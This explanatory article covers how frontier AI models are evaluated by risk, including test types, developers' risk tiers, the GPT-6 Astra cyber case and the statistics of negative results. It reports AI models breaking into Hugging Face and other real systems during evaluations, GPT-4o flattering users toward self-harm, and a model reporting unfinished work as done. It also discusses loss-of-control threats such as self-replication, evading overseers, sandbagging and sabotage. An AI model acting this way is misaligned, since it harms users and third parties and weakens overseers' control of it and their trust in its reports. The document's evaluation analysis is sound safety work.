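# Risk-based evaluation of frontier AI systems, from training to release

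## What does it mean to evaluate a frontier AI system by risk?

Risk-based evaluation means testing highly capable AI models for abilities and tendencies that could lead to severe harm, and testing most rigorously where a model could plausibly do the most damage. Developers do most of this testing on their own models, while government institutes and independent groups check part of it. The results inform decisions about who may use a model, what protections it needs, and sometimes whether the company should hold it back.

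The practice concerns frontier models, a term with two definitions in use. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI relative to other models, as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines it by potential harm, as highly capable AI that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. OpenAI's Astra, which the company was preparing for release in August 2026, fits both. A model that led the field in 2023 no longer meets the first definition, but it can still meet the second because it remains as capable of helping to cause harm as it was then.

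### Kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, gives a typical example from computer security in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers hide a "flag", usually a short string of text, in a target computer system, give the model software tools, and check whether it finds the flag. A program can score the result without a human judge.

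A behaviour test, also called a propensity evaluation, measures what a model tends to do when it is free to choose. To test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, researchers might show a model a plainly bad plan and count how often it praises the plan. The model's ability is hardly in doubt, since a frontier model can usually point out the flaws when asked. Developers can still miss such tendencies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, cites GPT-4o as an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect how sycophantic the model was, and it went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

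A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of testers trying, with all filters and refusals in place, to get information that would help someone create a new pathogen. It contrasts this with a "maximal capability evaluation", which testers usually run before safeguards are added, using every tool relevant to the threat they are studying, including extra training. The same model can look alarming in the capability evaluation and harmless in the safeguard test. Both results matter, because someone who steals the model or gets around its refusals has something closer to the unprotected version.

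A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, for instance a few hundred multiple-choice questions on virology that every new model answers under the same conditions. Benchmarks are a format and can serve any of the purposes above. Two other common formats are red-teaming and controlled trials. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and adapt their approach to the model they are testing. In a controlled trial, one group of people works on a task with the model and another works without it, for example with only web search. The difference in performance between the groups is the model's uplift.

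### Hazard, capability and risk

None of these tests measures risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. It defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. Risk combines the probability and the severity of a harm. For example, a criminal gang's attack on a hospital network is a hazard, a model's skill at finding software flaws is a capability, and the risk depends on how probable such attacks are and how badly they hurt people.

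This is the notion of risk used in safety engineering. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) trace it to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. They contrast it with the broader notion in ISO 31000, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and can include opportunities. They prefer the narrower notion for frontier AI because it focuses on harm to people.

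A hypothetical example shows how risk differs from capability. Suppose ten groups a year attempt some attack, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success. A model that raises the chance to 3 in 100 adds 0.2 expected successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If a filter stops three in four groups from using the model, the increase falls to 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years, although the model is just as capable. If there is no filter and news of the model leads thirty groups to try instead of ten, expected successful attacks rise from 0.1 a year without the model to 0.9 with it. A capability evaluation can help estimate the increase from 1 to 3 in 100, but not how many groups will try or how many people a successful attack would hurt.

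Developers build policy on capabilities partly because they can measure a capability before anyone has come to harm, whereas nobody has good statistics on attacks that have never happened. The UK government's paper also treats capabilities as the key driver of risk. This seems right but incomplete. A model that can't help with an attack doesn't increase the risk from that attack, whoever the attacker is, but capability is still only a proxy for risk. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' safety policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power.

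Safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that much of the work on arguing for a frontier model's safety focuses on the moment of deployment, and amounts to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none. Aircraft are safe to fly, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one step among many. They want AI developers to take the same approach, for example by changing the training to limit what a model learns about weapons. The criticism has force, but the comparison is not quite fair to AI developers. An aircraft designer knows fairly well what a wing will do before building it, while AI developers often discover a large model's abilities only after training, or even after release. They therefore have to rely more on tests than aircraft designers do, which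 is a concern given how the tests work.

A model that finds the flag has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or run out of time. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not imply that the risk is low, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

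Companies often make important decisions because they cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that, given Astra's strong results in preliminary tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's most serious level of cyber capability. In such cases a company is reporting uncertainty about a capability, not estimating risk, though it may have good reason to act on that uncertainty.

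### Threat models and the usual domains

Evaluators need a threat model to judge risk from a test result. A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would make a difference. Ideally, evaluators write it before the test, because the test's contents should depend on it.

The AI Security Institute describes how the risk being evaluated shapes the test. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, testers should give the model questions that sound like an inexperienced person's, which they can take from recorded conversations with such people. If the concern is a skilled, well-funded group, testers need to work much harder to draw out what the model can do. The institute also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is poor evidence about the rest. Where a direct test would be dangerous,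 such as making a real pathogen, evaluators use a harmless substitute and must then show that it resembles the real task closely enough. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a test should assume a particular kind of adversary, such as someone who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power to train it much further, rather than one with unlimited resources.

Biological and chemical weapons are among the four domains that recur across developers' policies. The usual threat model is a person or small group that intends harm but lacks expertise. Evaluators therefore test whether a model can supply the missing know-how, including the ability to work out why a procedure failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites 2025 research by Götting and colleagues in which frontier models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. This finding concerns the models'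 advice, and a different test is needed to establish whether a novice could carry it out at a laboratory bench.

In a cyber attack, a model may assist a person or carry out the whole attack itself. OpenAI's most serious level covers a model that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Evaluators would learn little about these abilities from a security quiz, so they need tasks in which the model takes many steps in a row, recovers from its mistakes and reaches a target.

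Automated AI research differs from the other risk domains because it need not involve an attacker or a direct victim. The worry is that models able to do the work of AI researchers would speed up AI development, so that dangerous abilities in the other domains arrive before anyone has built protections against them. Evaluators therefore test how well a model does research and engineering tasks from AI laboratories. The same skills have great commercial value, so developers will usually be both pleased and worried by a high score.

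Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The threat comes from the model itself, which would need both certain abilities, such as copying itself to other computers or getting around its overseers, and a tendency to use them against its developers' wishes. Because that tendency is part of the threat, behaviour tests matter more in this domain than in the others. Threat models also seem least mature here. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* placed autonomous replication, long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests among the company's "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models.

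Companies choose which risks to evaluate, and their lists differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement) and leaves persuasion to other company policies, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. A few developers also cover discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Most of these policies give less attention to unlawful surveillance, which reflects their focus on catastrophe more than any finding that surveillance is harmless.

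### Why the effort depends on the risk

Testing all of this thoroughly for every model would be slow and expensive, because expert red-teamers are scarce and trials with people take careful design and a lot of time. Most of that effort would also be wasted, since most AI models fall well short of the abilities described in the threat models. For this reason, the UK government addressed its 2023 paper to "a very small number" of organisations. It proposed that the intensity of testing before release should depend on the model's capabilities, its novelty, its expected uses and the number of people it would affect.

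The AI Security Institute applied the idea through three levels of testing, which it described as a pilot and an ideal it had not yet reached. Light tests are automatic, cover many areas and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they suggest a relevant jump in capability in a domain of concern, staff spend another one to two weeks on standard tests, tailoring their methods to the model and looking closely at individual successes and failures. A significant jump or a worrying finding leads to full expert red-teaming and perhaps a trial with people, which can take several weeks.

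The scheme depends on the light tests at the lowest level, because if they miss a dangerous ability, the heavier tests won't be run. AISI calls it an open question how far results at one level can predict results at the next. Choosing which models to test poses a similar problem. AISI has used training computation as a rough guide to which models deserve attention, and admits that this could overlook others that pose a risk.

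### The life of a model

A model's lifecycle begins with planning, when the developer chooses its size and training data and can test earlier models for hints of what the new one will do. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing power, the model learns patterns from vast amounts of data. Post-training refines its abilities and behavior, for example by rewarding good answers. In many cases, internal deployment follows, in which the company's own staff use the model. The developer then releases it to outsiders, through an online service or as files that anyone can download. During the long period of use that follows, the developer may update the model or connect it to new tools.

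Harm can occur well before release. The 2023 British paper pointed out that a dangerous model might leak, be stolen, or cause harm inside the company. By August 2026, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had since found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the vocabulary above, the evaluation itself had become a hazard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra as grounds for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

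### Where the practice comes from

The British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper lists nine processes that AI companies were using or that researchers had proposed, none of which the government required. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", contains the core of later risk-based evaluation: a company assesses a model's risks before and during development, decides in advance which results would be too dangerous, commits to specific protections for each of these thresholds, and prepares to pause if the protections are not ready.

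Sixteen companies then agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. More organisations had joined the companies' commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit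 2024* (2024).

Some developers had published such frameworks before Seoul, and many more did so afterwards; twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025 alone. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent. Companies are still revising their frameworks; Axios reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planned to rewrite its own.

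## How do developers sort models into risk tiers?

A developer's safety framework sets capability thresholds, which describe what a dangerous model could do in each domain. A model's risk tier depends on which thresholds it has crossed or may have crossed. The same model can be in a high tier for cyber security and a lower one for biology. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs first, and all three have since changed their tiers substantially.

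### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while a Critical model opens a route that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its first framework also had low and medium levels, which the company dropped in April 2025 because it had not used them in its work.

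In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Without this fixed baseline, a new model could stay below High because an older one already gave the same help.

The AI self-improvement levels use a similar baseline. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

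For a model in the High tier, OpenAI must have security controls during development and, for biology and cyber security, safeguards against misuse before release. For a model in the Critical tier, it must have safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 framework didn't say what those safeguards would be, but it committed OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified them.

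OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

### Anthropic: four thresholds and two sets of measures

Anthropic used to have numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels, each of which paired a level of capability with required protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced this system when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds and uses the old level names only for protections that existing models already have.

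Two of the thresholds, which Anthropic elsewhere abbreviates as CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes would otherwise need to recruit.

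The third threshold covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that later leads to catastrophe. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety.

The fourth threshold is automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest pace that developers sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

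Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce progress twice as fast.

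The July version addresses the case where AI systems speed up research enormously but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down, so that overall progress continues at the same pace. Anthropic would not count this as a dramatic acceleration, because the trend might continue. AI could therefore contribute a great deal to AI research without crossing this part of the threshold.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ greatly. Once a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. This would probably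 require the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

### Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimum capability a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path if nobody takes protective measures. The company finds these levels by working backwards from the harm. For instance, a model reaches the cyber level if it can provide enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

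Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. Because it doesn't run its full assessment on every version of a model, a later version might cross a CCL between assessments. The alert threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare. When a model reaches it, staff work out how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. If they conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

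Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it publicly releases a model that reaches a CCL. If the CCL is for automated research, the company also requires a safety case before high-risk internal use, such as building its own security systems. Misuse CCLs don't require one before internal use.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for significant but not severe harm. One covers models that might evade basic oversight, and the other covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

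### A framework built on outcomes

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework in 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow lines, which mark early warning signs, and red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, separate the zones. Under the framework, developers can deploy green models routinely, must restrict yellow ones and add safeguards, and must suspend the development or deployment of red ones.

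Evaluators sort a model by its capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and the source of the threat. The same model could therefore be rated green in one setting and yellow in another. This comes closer to measuring risk than considering capabilities alone, but it requires more guesswork about who will misuse the model.

The wording of the thresholds below is shortened.

| Domain | Developer and level | Threshold | Consequence |
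|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for a novice making a known threat | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before release |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without people | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| | Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve existing protections |
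| | Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces scarce expertise needed for new catastrophic weapons | Extend protections to more uses, advise policymakers |
| | Google DeepMind, CCL (also radiological and nuclear) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Safety case before public release, stronger security |
| Cyber security | OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use |
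| | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or runs novel attacks from a broad goal | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| | Google DeepMind, CCL | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale | Safety case before public release, stronger security |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Equals a strong engineering assistant for every researcher | Security controls |
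| | OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| | Anthropic | Replaces all its researchers, or a sustained doubling of AI progress | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, outside review |
| | Google DeepMind, two CCLs | AI progress well above historical rates, or full automation of any capabilities team | Safety case before public release or high-risk internal use |
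| Loss of control | Anthropic | Widely trusted systems that could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage | Regular public risk reports |
| | Google DeepMind, TCL | Enough stealth and awareness that serious loss of control can't be ruled out | Periodic risk assessments |
| Several | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow line: early warning; red line: intolerable outcome | Restricted deployment; suspension |

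The developers agree fairly closely on thresholds for weapons and AI research, but not for cyber security. Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold, while OpenAI has two. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the higher one for the first time.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

The argument over OpenAI's Critical level began after another OpenAI model, which was unreleased, broke into Hugging Face in July. Two campaigners told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to have met the company's own definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that it had worked independently for a weekend and combined several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

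The wording makes it hard to tell whether the Hugging Face break-in meets the Critical threshold. One of the two ways to reach Critical involves "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the break-in involved only one company. The other is to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Whether the break-in qualifies that way depends on how novel the attack was and how well protected Hugging Face was.

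OpenAI added safeguards for Astra before it was certain of the model's risk tier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out the Critical level. The company tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, and paused any internal activity with it that did not yet meet the new requirements.

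The firm finding came on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that nobody had asked about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

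OpenAI described attacks on a browser and an operating system, and inferred that the ability extends to many critical systems. The attacks are strong evidence of skill, but they cover a narrower range of targets than the threshold does. Much critical infrastructure runs on similar software, so the inference is reasonable, but the attacks don't prove it.

By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. It is hard to tell from outside whether this satisfied the promise to halt development. For most of August, Astra was only possibly Critical, and OpenAI announced that it had reached that level at the same time as it announced that the safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI had by then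 said that the safeguards must robustly stop malicious users from developing serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to have updated the framework by this point, before any model reached Critical. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

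OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber functions at first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cyber security.

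### Precautionary placement

OpenAI's decision on 7 August is an example of precautionary placement, in which a developer treats a model as higher-tier because it cannot show that the model belongs in the lower tier. This reverses the burden of proof, so an inconclusive test counts in favour of more safeguards.

Applying extra safeguards can be sensible even when a model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that it has, *H* the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the harm is fifty times the cost, a probability above 2 per cent is enough. Nobody knows *H* precisely, but it is plausibly very large for the harms that these frameworks cover.

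Google DeepMind builds caution into its threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that threshold when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

Anthropic in effect applied part of a higher tier's requirements to its Claude Opus 4.6 model without placing the model in that tier. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had determined the model did not cross a threshold then called AI R&D-4, for automating the work of junior researchers. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, similar to the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

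Placing models in a higher risk tier as a precaution inconveniences users and can also make the tier less informative. If a developer's tests are too easy, every new model gets top marks and the developer can't rule out dangerous capabilities. The higher tier then fills up with models that differ widely in how dangerous they are, and outsiders learn little from the label. Better tests help developers identify dangerous models and lift unnecessary restrictions from others, although developers still have to decide how to weigh the results.

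### Who holds developers to their own tiers?

The dispute over Hugging Face shows how much depends on words such as "hardened" and "novel". The frameworks use similar words throughout, such as "meaningful" help, "significantly" more likely and "substantially" faster. Developers could define some of them more precisely, but it would be difficult to say exactly how much help to a novice counts as meaningful. Anthropic abandoned detailed criteria for future models partly for this reason. It says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

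Critics also object that thresholds describe what a model can do but not how likely harm is. This is mostly right about the thresholds but less so about the frameworks as a whole. OpenAI sets a minimum severity, and considers the likelihood of harm when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind considers how often people have attempted similar misuse and what other public models can already do. But neither company gives a maximum acceptable probability, so readers can't tell how much remaining risk either would accept.

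SaferAI, the French non-profit behind the low scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the companies against the standards of older safety-critical industries. The most common gaps included missing numerical limits on risk and missing capability thresholds at which a company would pause development. The scores measure written policies, and a company with a vague policy might still act carefully. But outsiders have little else to judge by, especially since developers decide for themselves whether they have met their policies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

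Developers can also change the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it would not release any model above medium risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework replaced that rule. A critique at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. This gap mattered sixteen months later, when OpenAI had a Critical model.

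Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. The February 2026 rewrite removed this pledge to pause. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, it lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

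Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A model that crossed only CB-2 would trigger neither promise. Anthropic has since clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances, which it was always free to do.

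The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one company might well achieve little. But making the pledge depend on competition also makes it much less useful to outsiders, who must now ask whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals as well as whether the protections are ready. The company judges where it stands largely on information that outsiders don't have.

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for adopting commitments before anyone knows how to write them well. He argued for promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have protections Y in place", with delays where necessary. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can agree on such a promise, because it imposes little burden if those models never arrive. Companies can also revise a voluntary policy much faster than a legislature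 can amend a law, which lets them learn from early mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. Karnofsky was not a neutral observer, since he is married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in 2025.

Some of the revisions since then support him. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of them clarified what a doubling of AI progress means after readers and staff had found problems with the definition. The company probably would not have found those problems without publishing a threshold and trying to apply it. An earlier version required a safety margin between a model and the next threshold, but Anthropic dropped that requirement because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

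The removal of the pause pledge is harder to defend in this way. Karnofsky's formula includes delay, and the "then" half of an if-then commitment is much weaker without it. Anthropic had learned only that pausing might have serious drawbacks if competitors carried on, which was already foreseeable in 2023, and not that pausing was unworkable. Karnofsky's argument gives developers good reason to correct a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but much less reason to relax what happens when a model crosses it.

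## How do test results become a judgement about a tier?

Capability thresholds describe abilities in words, but most tests produce scores, so a developer needs an argument to connect a score to a tier. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report on its members' practices, the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that can support such an argument. They differ in cost and in what the developer has to assume.

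### Three kinds of assessment

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer infers that the new one is too. If the two are about equally capable and the older one is safe because of its safeguards, the developer can give the new one the same safeguards. Anthropic used this kind of comparison to place Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research, because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

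This argument works only if the judgement on the older model was right and the dangerous ability rises and falls with the test scores. A mistake about the older model carries over to every model that the developer compares with it. The comparison can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that has gained a new way of helping with laboratory work, for example, may need thorough testing even if its general scores are unremarkable. Small improvements can also add up until a model reaches the threshold, even if each model seemed safe compared with the one before. Developers may therefore decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a certain gain in performance or a certain length of time, however distant the threshold seems.

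A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think is necessary for the harm. Suppose they believe that novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills. If the model can't give novices those skills, the developer infers that this obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. If the model can, it removes that obstacle, but others may remain, so the result doesn't show that novices could cause the harm.

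The weak point is the experts' choice of bottleneck. One agreed bottleneck is coming up with ideas for new biological threats, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails at this may still help in ways that nobody has tested. An attacker could also combine two models, each good at what the other does badly. Setting the pass mark also requires judgement. Some developers base it on the performance of human experts, which assumes that novices become dangerous only as they approach expert level. The result also goes out of date, because better prompts and tools can give the model a missing skill months after release.

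In a threat simulation assessment, testers run much of the harmful process from start to finish, using safe stand-ins. Novices might attempt a series of pathogen-related laboratory steps, with one group using the model and another using only ordinary online resources. In cyber security, the model might attack a test network without human guidance. If the model makes little difference, the developer can conclude that the risk is low without knowing which step is the bottleneck.

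Here the developer assumes that the simulation is realistic and large enough to detect a difference. The simulation may exaggerate the danger, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. It may also miss a real effect if it has few participants.

As their models improve, developers can no longer rely on the arguments that take less work. A relative assessment takes days and is usually enough for a model below the frontier. When a model outscores everything the developer has judged before, there is no safe model to compare it with, so the developer has to look for skills the model lacks, which can take a couple of weeks. If the developer finds none, it can run a simulation or add safeguards as a precaution. In practice, developers don't follow this order strictly, and simulations take so many resources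 that the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from models in general.

Anthropic had to change how it assessed models against its automated research threshold. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it relied on its finding about a more capable earlier model. Mythos 5 was more capable than any of its predecessors, so the company had to judge it directly, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of its automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer show what a model lacked. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, it found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.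 The examples are persuasive, though the counts would be easier to interpret next to similar ones for human researchers.

By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said this was because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability.

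### Why it is harder to show that a model can't

As the hidden-flag test illustrated, a failure is weaker evidence than a success, unless the model succeeded by cheating or by remembering the answer from its training data. But repeated failures put an upper limit on the model's likely success rate.

Suppose that a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

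(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26 per cent. A model that succeeds that often would still fail all 10 attempts in 5 per cent of such tests. The limit falls to about 3 per cent after 100 failures with no successes, and to 1 per cent after roughly 300. One success in 10 attempts shows that the model can do the task but not that it can do it reliably, because the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.3 and 45 per cent.

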